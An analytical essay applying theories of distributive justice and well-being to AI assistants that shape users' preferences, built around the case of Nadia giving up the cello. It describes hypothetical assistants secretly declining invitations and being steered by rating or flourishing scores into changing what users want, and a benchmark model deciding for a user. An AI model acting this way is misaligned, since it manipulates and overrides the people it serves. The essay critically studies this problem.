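Rawls also says that we can hold people responsible for their aims only if we assume that they can regulate and revise those aims. He doesn't discuss technology that interferes with this ability, but his point applies to it. If an assistant makes it harder for Nadia to reconsider how she lives, it also weakens the case for holding her responsible for the result.

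Not every version of the theory would help her. Arneson constructs one in which everybody receives a fair share on reaching adulthood and is from then on fully responsible for their choices and for any further process that alters their values. Under this version, an adult who signed up for an assistant would have no complaint, however much it changed her. That seems reasonable for someone who joins a monastery knowing what monasteries do, but it is hard to accept when the person couldn't see the process.

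### Bare persons

Rawls contrasts his own view with a society whose members all agree that the good is satisfaction. They could compare any two lives with a single function:

w = u(x, y)

Here x describes a person's circumstances, such as possessions, rights and opportunities, and y describes the person, including abilities, aims and desires. The result, w, is how well off the person is overall. Everyone in this society would try to raise w by improving x, by altering y, or both. For questions of justice Rawls replaces the function with

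g = f(xᵢ, p)

where xᵢ is the bundle of primary goods that person *i* holds, and g is its value on an index. The term p covers only what makes someone a free and equal member of society, and it is the same for everybody. Nadia's desires appear nowhere in it, so changing them can't change g.

Rawls calls people who would live by the first function *bare persons*. They are ready to take up any new conviction, and to drop any attachment or loyalty, if doing so promises more overall satisfaction. He thinks such a person no longer leads a life that expresses a character or a devotion to anything in particular.

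An assistant trained to raise Nadia's ratings can improve her evenings (x) or change Nadia herself (y), and nothing in the score favours the first. This application to assistants is an inference, but it closely fits the mathematics of the training objectives. The assistant treats her as a bare person whether or not she is one. Bob, in Carroll and colleagues' example, was certainly not one, but the sum of his scores still favoured converting him.

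Rawls counts the capacity to revise one's aims among the things that matter most, so the objection is not to change itself. A bare person gives up the cello because she would score higher without it, whereas someone who revises her conception of the good gives it up because she no longer thinks it worth the trouble. These reasons are hard to distinguish in practice, because people leave vocations that make them miserable, and misery is decent evidence that something was wrong with the vocation.

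A utilitarian can also reply that she loves her own quartet as stubbornly as anyone and uses satisfaction only to judge social policy. Rawls grants that he hasn't shown utilitarianism to be false or incoherent. His argument seems stronger against a training objective than against a moral philosophy, because a utilitarian can have loyalties that her theory doesn't mention, while an objective rewards only what someone wrote into it.

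### Being wrong about what matters

Rawls's conception of the citizen includes an interest in being able to revise one's aims. Will Kymlicka, a Canadian political philosopher, argues for that interest in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989). He says people want to lead a good life, and they can be mistaken about what that is. Someone can achieve everything she planned and realise at sixty that it wasn't worth doing. If she cares about living well, and not just about carrying out her plans, she has reason to want to be able to discover the mistake earlier. For that, she needs to know of other ways to live, be able to assess them, and be free to act on her conclusion.

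We can't tell from this argument whether Nadia was wrong about the cello in January or is wrong about it in December. That suits an assessor, who shouldn't decide whether she ought to play. It is also a reason against lock-in, because an assistant that held her to her January aims might be preserving a mistake.

Communitarian critics of liberalism doubt that people can stand back from their deepest attachments in this way. A nurse who tried to judge her faith from outside might find she had nothing left to judge it with. Kymlicka replies that she needn't set aside all her commitments at once. She can question one while relying on the others, and later question one of those.

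But if revision matters because it corrects mistakes, an assistant that spots mistakes better than its users could apparently do the revising for them. Kymlicka resists this by adding that people have to lead their lives from the inside, by their own beliefs about what is valuable. Nadia does live by her own beliefs in December, so this reply protects her only if we may also ask whether she had a fair chance to form them. Ronald Dworkin makes that fair chance a condition of a just distribution.

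### An auction of studio evenings

Rawls doesn't say how to weigh one primary good against another, and in the simplest version of his theory he compares only income and wealth. Dworkin proposes a way to tell whether bundles of different things are equal. He imagines shipwrecked people on a desert island who receive equal amounts of money and bid for everything on it. *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* describes how they keep dividing the lots until the market clears and nobody wants to run the auction again. The outcome then passes the *envy test*, which means no one prefers someone else's bundle to their own. According to Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24*, the auction uses prices because the value of a person's share should reflect how much other people lose by going without it.

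The test allows for different ambitions. Clayton (2000) explains in *The Resources of Liberal Equality* that somebody who chooses badly paid work in the service of others is not disadvantaged if she wouldn't swap both her job and her pay for a richer person's. The test also covers expensive tastes. Louis, one of Dworkin's characters, cultivates tastes that take more resources to satisfy, and ends up with less welfare than his neighbours. He may keep his tastes, but the others owe him nothing because he doesn't prefer anyone else's bundle.

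Suppose Nadia and Omar have 100 tokens each, and the lots are ten evenings in a music studio and ten film subscriptions, all of which they can split. The price of each lot is the total bid for that kind of lot divided by ten. Nadia bids with her January preferences in the first auction and with the preferences she has after the assistant's influence in the second. Omar bids 60 on the studio and 40 on films in both.

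| | First auction | Second auction |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's bids (studio, films) | 80, 20 | 20, 80 |
| Omar's bids (studio, films) | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| Price of a studio evening | 140/10 = 14 | 80/10 = 8 |
| Price of a film subscription | 60/10 = 6 | 120/10 = 12 |
| Nadia gets | 5.7 evenings, 3.3 subscriptions | 2.5 evenings, 6.7 subscriptions |
| Omar gets | 4.3 evenings, 6.7 subscriptions | 7.5 evenings, 3.3 subscriptions |

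Both auctions pass the envy test. Each bundle costs exactly 100 tokens, so Nadia and Omar could each have bought the other's, but each preferred their own. The test compares people at a single time, so it doesn't explain why the price of a studio evening fell from 14 to 8 tokens.

We could try to make it notice by keeping Nadia's January preferences for the second auction. Economists often use a simple formula for someone who always spends a fixed fraction *a* of her money on one of two goods. With s evenings and f subscriptions, the value of a bundle to her is

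sᵃ × f¹⁻ᵃ

Judged by Nadia's January preferences (*a* = 0.8), her second bundle is worth 3.0 and Omar's is worth 6.4, so she would envy him badly. The theory doesn't settle which preferences the test should use, and *Reformulating Equality of Resources* argues that Dworkin was too imprecise about it. But January preferences would be the wrong choice, because Nadia would then fail the test just as badly in version C.

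Dworkin thought a division could pass the envy test and still be unfair. He imagines a divider who trades everything on the island for plovers' eggs and old claret, then hands out identical bundles. Nobody envies anyone else's bundle, but a man who hates both eggs and claret has good grounds to complain. The test also misses what Nadia's assistant did, which was to tamper with her preferences rather than the goods.

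### Freedom before the bidding starts

In "What Is Equality? Part 3" (1987), Dworkin asks which liberties people must have for the auction to be fair. According to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, Dworkin sees no genuine conflict between liberty and equality, because liberty is a condition of equality. One of Dworkin's requirements, the *principle of authenticity*, is that bidders must be free to form their convictions and aims, and to reflect on them, before their bids can count as the measure of a fair share.

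Nadia's second bid fails this condition in version B. She bid 20 tokens on the studio because her interest had faded during a year in which the assistant kept the invitations from her, and they were the main thing she needed to think about. In version C, the same bid passes unless the assistant talked her into it in ways she couldn't follow. Version A also passes. The natural remedy in B is to show her the invitations, give her time to think and hold the auction again. If she still bids 20, the distribution stands.

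If Nadia bids 80 again, Omar loses 3.2 studio evenings. By the same formula, with *a* at 0.6, the assistant's influence on her had raised the value of his bundle from 5.1 to 5.4. He did nothing wrong and may have started an album. When an assistant changes what one person wants, it changes the prices everyone else faces, but welfarist accounts of Nadia's loss leave Omar out. An assistant with two million users could affect prices enough to determine whether there is a studio.

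This argument extends Dworkin's principle further than he did. He was mainly concerned with what the law may forbid, and no law kept Nadia from rehearsals. The principle also doesn't specify how much reflection is enough, and it requires only that people have the freedom, not that they use it. If the assistant had forwarded every invitation and simply made staying in delightful, a resource egalitarian would probably have no objection, however much she changed. People who find that case disturbing need a different principle to explain why.

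### Tastes that nobody chose

In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Cohen (1989) disagrees with Dworkin about which disadvantages people should be compensated for. He says egalitarians want to stop exploitation and *brute luck* from determining what people get. Brute luck is luck that doesn't result from a gamble the person could have avoided. A man who shops at Fortnum's, an expensive London grocer, because he can't be bothered to walk to the market shouldn't expect other people to pay for it, but someone who needs dialysis can expect help. Cohen's test is whether a disadvantage comes from choice or from luck, and it applies to shortages of both resources and welfare. He calls the aim *equal access to advantage*, which is broader than Arneson's equal opportunity for welfare because advantage includes more than welfare.

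Tastes can be bad luck too. In Clayton's account of the dispute, Paul can't help loving photography, which is expensive, while Fred likes fishing, which is cheap. Cohen would compensate Paul because he didn't choose his taste, but Dworkin would not. Cohen also describes a man whose legs are paralysed and who can move his arms well but feels pain in them afterwards. Equality of resources can justify giving him a wheelchair. Cohen argues that justifying medicine for the pain requires admitting that welfare matters too.

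Dworkin replies that what caused a person's disadvantage is a separate question from who should pay for it. Even if Paul didn't cause his taste, it doesn't follow that others should pay for it. People don't usually regard their own convictions and ambitions as misfortunes, and it would be odd to ask for sympathy for thinking that Mozart is worth the price of a ticket. Dworkin makes an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have.

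AI assistants make this reply harder to defend. Suppose Omar's assistant books him slightly better restaurants each month, because he rates them slightly higher, until the places he used to love disappoint him. He thinks he has developed good taste. By Dworkin's standard he has no complaint, since he doesn't want to be rid of the taste. If he then sees a chart of a year's bookings beside his ratings, the taste may well start to look like something that happened to him. Cohen's account gets this case right more easily. If the developer took a commission on each booking, Omar could also complain of exploitation.

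Cohen's revision helps Nadia less than one might hope. She didn't choose her new taste, but it is easy to satisfy, so it doesn't leave her short of welfare. On his view, she can claim that she lost a place in the quartet and a year's practice through brute luck, because she couldn't have avoided a risk she didn't know about.

Cohen later changed his position in "Expensive Taste Rides Again", a chapter of *Dworkin and his critics*. There he asks whether people can reasonably be held responsible for the fact that their taste is expensive, rather than whether they can be held responsible for the taste itself. The distinction matters in the auction, where Nadia may have chosen the cello knowingly, but a studio evening cost her 14 tokens partly because Omar wanted one too.

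### The same share, but less freedom

Version A has passed every test so far. Now suppose treatment would have let the injured Nadia play again, but she couldn't afford it. She and Omar each have 100 tokens, but only he can use a studio evening to make music.

Sen had this kind of case in mind in *Equality of What?* (1979). He argues that an index of primary goods would work well if people were very much alike, but they differ in health, age, climate, temperament and even body size, so equal bundles leave them able to do very different things. Sen wants to compare people's *capabilities*, meaning what they are able to do and be. He also criticises utilitarianism. If a disabled man gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does, a utilitarian who wants the largest total will give the wizard more money. A developer that divided its effort to maximise total ratings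 would favour its most easily delighted customers for the same reason.

Rawls partly concedes this point. He assumes that all citizens have physical and mental capacities within a normal range, sets aside special medical needs, and says in a footnote that Sen's approach may be an essential complement to his own for such needs. Dworkin counts health and talent as personal resources. Since nobody can transfer these, he asks how much insurance people would have bought against lacking them if they had been well informed and equally well off but ignorant of their own risks. Those who turn out to need it would then receive the average amount. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being Fall 2023* (2023) raises two doubts: nobody chose to buy the hypothetical insurance, and the average policy might not cover what a disabled person needs.

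Bernard Williams offers a different defence of Rawls in *freer than others*, in the London Review of Books. He observes that freedom is itself one of the primary goods, so Sen can hardly object that they are all merely means to freedom, although Rawls's definition of a primary good doesn't fit freedom very neatly.

Sen still seems right that an assessor most needs to know what each user can do with the resources she has. A developer can give every user the same log of declined invitations. Omar reads his on the train in five minutes, but a user who sees poorly, works nights or panics at long lists is much less likely to change her mind because of hers. If she lacks the money for physiotherapy, a better log won't help her, and her claim is against her society rather than the company that made the assistant.

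### What revision requires from an assistant

Little writing directly addresses what users need from an assistant to revise their aims. The closest is *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), which criticises much work on AI ethics for treating the options in a decision as already settled. It proposes judging AI systems partly by how they affect people's capacity to understand, revise and take ownership of the future that the system makes salient to them. The rest of the case has to come from theories developed for citizens.

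| What the user needs | Where the literature supports it | What is inferred about assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Visible alternatives | Rawls says people need diverse opportunities to act on a decision to revise. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* applies a similar idea to AI. | Users should be able to see what the assistant turned down or left out. |
| Time | Arneson reports that Rawls later proposed counting leisure as a primary good, so that people who choose not to work don't appear to be among the worst off. | Users need time to think before an assistant treats a passing wish as settled. |
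| Privacy | Rawls lists freedom of thought and the integrity of the person, but doesn't discuss personal data. | Users should be able to explore a doubt without the assistant recording it and acting on it. |
| Leaving with one's data | Freedom of movement and occupation is only a loose analogy. | Users should be able to change assistants without losing years of records. |

These needs can conflict. The assistant in version B gave Nadia more free time than she had ever had, but kept her from knowing what she might do with it. Rawls would refuse to trade a basic liberty for more leisure or income, and he holds that citizens can't give up such liberties even if they want to. A rehearsal invitation isn't a basic liberty, though the closest one is freedom of association. Declining Nadia's invitations without telling her interferes with that freedom, but probably isn't the kind of violation Rawls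 meant. A safer claim is that the free time was worth less to her because she didn't know how else she could have used it.

Visibility can conflict with privacy, since a log that shows Nadia what the assistant did is also a record of her life. The resource egalitarian has a modest practical advantage here, because a developer can check whether users are able to see and reverse the assistant's decisions without asking how anybody feels. Cohen jokes about an official from the Ministry of Equality who knocks on the door to ask whether you are unusually happy today, and he allows that measuring resources might be less intrusive than measuring welfare.

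Moving data to a new assistant can also recreate the problem the user was trying to escape. Suppose Nadia grows suspicious and switches to a rival, bringing five years of history with her. The new assistant reads that she likes her evenings easy and has accepted no rehearsals for a year, so it starts declining them on the first day. She needs to be able to take her records and leave behind the conclusions the old assistant drew from them.

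## Judge the loss by a list of objective goods

A resource egalitarian has little objection to an assistant that forwards every invitation but makes Nadia's evenings at home so pleasant that she stops wanting to go out. By December, a welfarist who judges her well-being by what she wants may not object either. Some people would still think she was better off with her quartet than with a year of well-chosen films, whatever she prefers now.

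Objective-list theorists can agree with them. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) describes their theory as the view that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. He suggests the good things might include knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and being aware of true beauty. The bad things might include being deceived, manipulated or deprived of liberty.

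One of Parfit's examples against the rival theories resembles the case of an assistant. Someone injects you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which is neither pleasant nor painful to take, and you will always have plenty. If your life goes better the more your desires are fulfilled, weighted by their strength, the injection improves your life. Parfit finds this implausible and proposes counting only your preferences about your life as a whole. You would prefer not to be an addict, both before the injection and after it. His proposal works here because the addict regrets the addiction. Nadia has no regrets in December in version B, because her view of her life as a whole has changed along with her plans for Thursday evening.

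Parfit also discusses Rawls's example of a man who could do important work in applied mathematics but prefers, knowing this, to spend his life counting blades of grass. If informed preferences decide what is good for people, counting grass could be the best life for him. Parfit doubts that it is an adequate defence to say that nobody is like this, because anyone who admits that the man would be wrong about his own good has already given up the theory. The defence is weaker still if an assistant trained to earn high ratings can teach its users to want very little.

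### Four lists

Philosophers have proposed many lists. The ones below come from John Finnis's *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986), Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) and a 2013 article by Guy Fletcher.

| | Goods | What Nadia loses in version B |
|---|---|---|
| Finnis | Life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness, religion | Play, aesthetic experience, friendship, and perhaps practical reasonableness, which includes shaping one's own life by good judgement |
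| Griffin | Accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment, deep personal relationships, and the basic conditions of a human life, including autonomy and liberty | Accomplishment, perhaps autonomy, and a deep relationship if she was close to the other players |
| Nussbaum | Being able to have life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; a relationship with other species; play; control over one's environment | Some opportunities for play and affiliation, though she probably stays above any reasonable minimum |
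| Fletcher | Achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue | Achievement and friendship |

These losses are the same in spring, when Nadia still misses the cello, as in December, when she doesn't. An assistant can't remove friendship from Finnis's list by making her indifferent to her friends. But the entries for enjoyment, happiness and pleasure depend on how she feels, and by December the assistant has improved them.

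The lists are less useful for telling the three versions of her year apart. She ends up without the cello in all of them, so she loses roughly the same play and aesthetic experience whether she was injured, not told about invitations or bored with Haydn. Version B differs because the assistant refused invitations she never saw. Finnis and Griffin can count that against practical reasonableness or autonomy, but Fletcher's list includes neither good. Parfit's examples of bad things look more promising, but nobody lied to Nadia or set out to manipulate her.

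### Why Arneson changed his mind

Arneson gave up his preference theory of welfare in the late 1990s, and *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) traces his reasons. He had hoped to deal with adaptive preferences by counting only idealised ones. This works if an unjust life has only stopped someone from thinking clearly. But Arneson saw that it might also change her so thoroughly and permanently that she would still endorse her narrow wants if she knew all the facts. His old theory implied that she was then living a good life, and he could no longer believe that.

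Arneson also argued that having a right to run their own lives doesn't make people right about what is good for them. The grass-counter may be entitled to count grass and still be wasting his life. A third reason was that people want many things that have nothing to do with their own good, such as food for strangers in a famine. A desire theorist has to exclude such wants, and Arneson thought nobody could do this without already having some other idea of what a person's good is.

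Sumner objected that desire theorists and objective-list theorists could list the same goods, so a list alone isn't a theory. Arneson answered that the items have a different status in each theory. If people stopped caring about friendship, even under suitable conditions for judging it, a desire theorist would have to remove it from the list, while an objective-list theorist would say that people had stopped caring about something good. This difference hardly matters while nearly everyone wants friends, but it would matter a great deal if assistants became such good company that people lost interest in each other.

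Under Arneson's new position, an assistant could still make a person count as better off by changing what she wants. He allows that fulfilling a person's important aims may itself be one of the goods on the list, with the person deciding which aims are important. An assistant could then increase that good by giving Nadia easier aims. The other goods would not change, so the theory protects her only to the extent that it gives them weight.

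### Goods that leave a person cold

Suppose somebody takes the December Nadia back to rehearsals, where she plays well but is bored throughout. Has her life improved? The philosopher Peter Railton argued in 1986 that what is good for a person must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware of the facts. He thought an account of her good would be alienated from her if it might not appeal to her at all.

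Fletcher replies that the goods on his list already involve the person's own attitudes. Nobody can be friends with people she doesn't care about, or achieve something she wasn't trying to do. So the theory implies that the bored Nadia is missing these goods, even though she doesn't feel the lack, but it doesn't imply that dragging her to rehearsals helps her. His reply seems right about friendship. It is less convincing for knowledge, which a person can have without caring about it, but Fletcher leaves knowledge off his list.

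According to *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism*, Dworkin makes the stronger demand that nothing can contribute to the value of a person's life, except as a means, unless that person endorses it. On this view, if a misanthrope thinks other people's love is worthless, their love does him no good. Dworkin contrasts this with the additive view, on which love would benefit the misanthrope anyway, and more so if he endorsed it. Kymlicka's claim that people must lead their lives from the inside is a version of the same demand.

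Arneson answers with the example of Samantha, who has written an excellent poem but denies that it adds anything to her life because she has unthinkingly picked up a silly theory of art. Arneson says the poem is still an achievement for her, and that it would be odd if holding a bad theory could cancel that achievement. The philosopher Thomas Hurka had already suggested a middle position, in which a good that someone fails to endorse is worth less to her but still worth something.

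Whether the list protects Nadia depends on this dispute. If a good counts only when she endorses it, the assistant can remove the value of music from her life by putting her off music, and the objective list has the same weakness as a desire theory. Dworkin partly guards against this by refusing to count an endorsement that someone secured by damaging the person's ability to reflect. But then we have to decide whether a year of easy evenings damaged Nadia's ability to reflect. Arneson avoids this question because he doesn't require endorsement, though he has to accept that something she will never value might make her better off.

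*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* proposes, as a compromise, that a listed good benefits a person unless she would rationally reject it after reflection. Nadia wouldn't have to love the cello to benefit from it, and Samantha's silly theory wouldn't stop her poem from benefiting her. But a person might well reject the good if an assistant had permanently shaped her reflection, which is the case that led Arneson away from preferences.

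### Who writes the list

Finnis's list includes religion and Fletcher's doesn't. Philosophers can leave that disagreement unresolved, but a developer has to pick a list, and users may not share the developer's views. Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, made a well-known attempt at a widely acceptable list. He looked for things that nearly everyone wants and that people want for their own sake, and arrived at five: being happy with one's life, health of body and mind, a sense of purpose, good character and close relationships. He then added financial and material stability because it helps people keep the others. Choosing the goods by what people want makes the list easier to agree on, but a large enough change in what people want could change the list.

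*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) turned these six dimensions into a test for language models, the Flourishing AI Benchmark, and added a seventh, faith and spirituality. VanderWeele had treated religious community as a route to flourishing rather than a part of it. The benchmark's developers, led by the company Gloo, justified the addition by citing the importance of spiritual life to millions of people and research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture.

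A later experiment shows how much scores depend on the outlook of whoever writes the marking scheme. Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, scored 20 models on a revised set of 807 questions, once with the general marking scheme and once with a Christian one. The average score fell from 78 out of 100 to 61. The faith score fell from 79 to 48, but the health score fell only from 80 to 75. The ranking also changed. Grok 4 tied for first with 85 under the general scheme but scored 63 under the Christian one, which Qwen3 235B led with 70.

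In one example, a user asks how to forgive a close friend. A typical model answer recommends journaling, therapy and time, and adds that letting go of resentment often helps the person who forgives. This answer scores lower under the Christian scheme because it treats forgiveness as a way of coping. Skytland and colleagues argue that such answers aren't neutral, because they put individual autonomy and subjective well-being first. Their point is fair and applies to this whole inquiry, since someone who thinks a good life consists in obedience to God may not rank the freedom to revise very highly. But their evidence is limited to model answers judged by other models playing Christian experts, so it doesn't show that anyone's faith weakened.

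### When the user disagrees

If people can be wrong about their own good, someone else might know better. Arneson accepts that overriding a competent adult's choice for her own good can be justified in principle. In practice he wants governments to hold back, because autonomy is valuable in itself, governments are bad at paternalism, and paternalism stigmatises the people it is meant to help. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* argues that a list of goods can't adequately support this restraint.

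An assistant weakens two of his three reasons. It may know a user's habits better than any civil servant could, and it can interfere without anybody else noticing, so the user suffers less stigma. His case then rests mostly on the value of autonomy.

Some interference seems fine even so. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, borrow an example in which two friends are chatting on a subway platform. One of them wants to go uptown but, distracted, steps onto a downtown train, and the other drags him off. London and Heidari think this is justified because it meets four conditions:

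- The friend knows what he would choose if he were well informed and thought about it.
- He is missing a fact that would change his choice.
- There is no time to tell him.
- Grabbing his arm costs him less than the wrong train would.

These conditions depend on the person's own considered values rather than on a list of objective goods. They also leave an assistant very little room, because it can nearly always message the person. In version B, the assistant had a whole year to mention the rehearsals.

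### What she does and what she could do

Unlike the others in the table, Nussbaum's list consists of capabilities, or real opportunities. On a list of achievements, Nadia has lost music as much in version C as in version B, since she isn't playing in either. On a list of capabilities, she loses little in C as long as she can still go back. In B her opportunity shrank, because she didn't know about the rehearsals and the quartet eventually replaced her. A capability list therefore matches most people's reactions better, and it gives the assistant no reason to make her play.

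It also leaves people free to knowingly go without something. London and Heidari mention someone who works longer hours than she needs to because she finds the work fulfilling. She has the capability to rest but doesn't use it. Forcing her to take a holiday would add rest to her list of achievements but override her idea of a good life.

But capabilities are harder to observe than achievements, and some disappear when people don't use them. If Nadia in version C never practises, she won't be able to play properly in a few years, even though she made every choice herself. London and Heidari treat a person's skills as fixed during an interaction, but acknowledge that skills change over longer periods. For an assistant that works with someone for years, we need an account of those changes.

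Their model is the most precise attempt to apply capabilities to AI assistance. Let Q be the set of ways of living that are open to a person, given her resources, her abilities and the society around her. Information counts as a resource, so hiding an invitation can shrink Q. Let Q* be the ways of living in Q that keep her above a minimum level of every basic capability, for which they suggest Nussbaum's ten. An interaction with an AI system is permissible only if some such life remains open to her afterwards:

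Q*′ ≠ ∅

The prime marks the set after the interaction. This condition doesn't depend on what she wants, but it is very weak. If she had a hundred acceptable ways to live and the assistant closed off ninety-nine, the condition would still be met because one would remain. London and Heidari deliberately chose it as a minimum to which everyone is entitled, and they add another condition to protect individual plans.

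For that, they use a function v that scores each way of living on the things the person values. M is the set of lives in Q that no other life in Q beats, where beating means scoring at least as high on everything and higher on something. The condition is that for every life b in M, some life b′ in Q′ must score at least as high on everything:

v(b′) ≥ v(b)

Suppose that in January Nadia values music and rest, and has three ways to spend her weeks.

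| | Music | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearse and practise | 8 | 3 |
| Stay in | 1 | 8 |
| Stay up half the night on her phone | 1 | 2 |

Staying in beats the phone, but neither staying in nor rehearsing beats the other, so both belong to M. When the assistant closes off rehearsals, no remaining option scores at least 8 for music and at least 3 for rest, so Version B fails the condition. If the same weeks are scored by what she values in December, when only rest matters to her, staying in is the only member of M. It is still available, so closing off rehearsals is permissible.

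The model thus protects Nadia's cello only through the part that depends on her values. London and Heidari say that they treat a person's values as fixed and leave changes for later work. One natural extension would require the assistant to satisfy the condition by both her January and her December values. This would keep rehearsals available without locking her in to music. It could become burdensome, though, if an assistant had to keep open everything its user had ever cared about.

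### Autonomy as one of the goods

If the trouble with version B is that the assistant made a decision that was Nadia's to make, a developer could add autonomy to the list. Griffin does so, and Nussbaum's practical reason is close to it. Nadia would then have a complaint even if she is content, since she has lost some autonomy whether or not she cares about it. A desire theorist could not say that so easily.

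The list's entry for autonomy explains why it matters whether Nadia has lost her autonomy, but it doesn't establish whether she has. To find out, an assessor would have to ask whether the influence was covert, or whether Nadia would disown her new wants on reflection. The problem started with these same disputed tests.

Autonomy is also only one good among several, so a large enough gain elsewhere could make up for losing it. If the assistant lowers Nadia's autonomy by 3 points and raises her health by 4 through better sleep, her total rises. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) tries to prevent this kind of trade. Ruan's "Flourishing Value Theory" measures a system's value by how much it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with a credible alternative. The capacity to revise one's ends is part of that value. Ruan also sets minimum levels, or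 floors, that gains elsewhere can't offset. The floors for agency include freedom from manipulation, meaningful consent, the ability to leave and the right to appeal to a human.

The theory concerns whole economies in which AI does much of the thinking, but Ruan discusses a case like Nadia's, in which an AI delegate pursues a person's stated aim while gradually narrowing her capacity to revise it. Ruan seems right to conclude that the more a system can shape preferences, the less its users' choices show about their welfare. However, somebody still has to specify the floors, and Ruan says that this takes public justification rather than a formula. A floor against manipulation would stop version B only if manipulation includes unintended effects.

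### Using the list as a target

A developer could train an assistant to score as high as possible on a list of objective goods. This is a form of what Carroll and colleagues call privileged reward, and it carries the risk they describe, that the assistant pursues the standard by steering the user. The user's wants could no longer corrupt the standard, but the assistant would still have a motive to change them. If friendship and achievement earn points, the assistant in version C has a reason to wear down Nadia's refusals, and it might do so by mentioning how disappointed the viola player sounded.

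Training also needs numbers. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), which sets out metrics to accompany Ruan's theory, calls for indicators of flourishing that developers can track in real time. An assistant can count rehearsals in a calendar much more easily than it can tell whether they mean anything to the cellist. If training rewards the count, the assistant may fill her calendar with rehearsals and still leave her without friends.

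The Flourishing AI Benchmark shows how the availability of datasets can shape a list of goods even when no model is trained on it. Its first version had 1,229 questions, more than three-quarters of which had fixed correct answers. The fixed-answer questions on health came from tests of anatomy, medicine and nutrition, and those on meaning and purpose came from a philosophy exam. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that the mix mainly reflects which datasets were available.

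Each dimension's score combines three parts: the share of factual questions the model gets right, the quality of its advice on that dimension, and the quality of its advice where answers about other subjects touch on it. Other language models judge the advice. The benchmark takes the geometric mean of the three, which means multiplying them and taking the cube root, so that one weak part pulls the score down. OpenAI's o3, the best of the 28 models in the 2025 test, got 74, 43 and 25 for faith:

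(74 × 43 × 25)^(1/3) ≈ 43

The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimensions rather than an ordinary average. o3 scored 72 overall, against a target of 90 that Hilliard and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. Across all 28 models, the average score was 81 for finances and 35 for faith.

The geometric mean prevents a model from making up for terrible advice about relationships with excellent advice about pensions. But if a developer trained on the score, the mean would also reward work on whichever area scored lowest. Ten more points for faith would raise o3's total by about 2.2, compared with about 1.1 for finances. The developer would therefore have about twice as much reason to improve the assistant's answers about faith as its answers about money, for every user. Under the Christian marking scheme, a model can also earn credit for bringing faith into answers about finance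 or health without being asked.

Hilliard and colleagues' scoring also poses a difficulty for anyone who wants users to decide for themselves. It gives zero to replies that defer or don't answer, the same as harmful ones. That makes sense when someone needs help with a budget, but if Nadia asks whether she should give up the cello, a reply that simply hands the question back to her would also score zero.

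Hilliard and colleagues offer their benchmark for evaluating models, and some of these problems arise only if a developer optimises for it. Ruan writes that a summary score may help people compare options for a particular decision, but it is "not a universal reward function".

### Using the list as a constraint

The developer could instead forbid the assistant to push any listed good below a minimum, and otherwise let it follow the user's wishes. This removes the incentive to steer Nadia towards the cello, because the assistant is not rewarded for exceeding the minimum. Disagreement over the list also matters less, since people who argue about the highest human good often agree that isolation, destitution and untreated illness are bad. The minimum would give some protection to a user whose assistant was gradually cutting her off from everyone she knew, even if she said she was happy.

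The constraint does little about narrowing that leaves a person with a decent life. If Nadia exchanges the cello for cooking and has friends round for dinner, she still has play, achievement and friendship, so the constraint is satisfied. That is the right result in version C, where she made the exchange herself. But the constraint is also satisfied in version B, where the assistant made it for her, because her life is just as far above the minimum. To rule out version B, the minimum would have to include a particular amount of music or company, and the assistant would then have to object to version C as well.

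Constraining the assistant's conduct works better here than setting requirements for the user's life. A developer could forbid the assistant from secretly declining invitations without deciding how much friendship anyone needs. But such a rule hardly depends on the list of objective goods.

### Using the list as a trigger

The assistant can also use the list to decide when to ask. If a good on the list seems to be disappearing from a user's life, the assistant points this out and she decides what to do. In version B, it might tell Nadia in March that it has declined nine rehearsals since January and ask whether she wants it to keep declining them. This resembles Khader's deliberative method, which starts from a vague idea of flourishing and leaves the details to the people concerned.

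A mistaken list does less damage when used like this. If an assistant asks an atheist once whether she misses going to church, she loses a few seconds, but an assistant with church attendance as a target might keep raising the subject. Asking can also pick up the harmless-looking narrowing that a minimum misses, because the assistant doesn't need to know whether giving up the cello is bad for Nadia. She can say in version C that she is happy as she is, but the question would be tactless in version A, since there she hurt herself and asked for help to stop.

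The timing of the assistant's question matters more than the exact contents of the list. In the earlier calculation, Nadia's wants changed after 26 weeks. In week ten she still wants to play and her answer will reflect that, but by December it will reflect the assistant's effect on her. A desire theorist could also recommend asking early, but wouldn't know what to ask about until she complained. The list includes things people often regret losing, so the assistant can ask about them before she stops minding.

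The assistant must then leave the answer to her. The best evidence on whether current models do this is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), which combined 26 benchmarks into 809 criteria for helpful and harmful behaviour. Ten models held 48,540 conversations of up to six turns with simulated teenagers and adults, who pushed them to fail. Models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. These figures were lower for agency and purpose (56.0% and 43.9%) and lower still for learning and skill development (45.9% and 16.3%).

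In one conversation, a simulated user was choosing between a stable job and a better one that meant moving away from family and friends. GPT-5.6 Terra first offered a way to compare the two and asked sensible questions. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it wrote "Turn down this offer." When challenged, it replied that it had sounded too certain. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count the answer as a failure because the model made the choice for the user.

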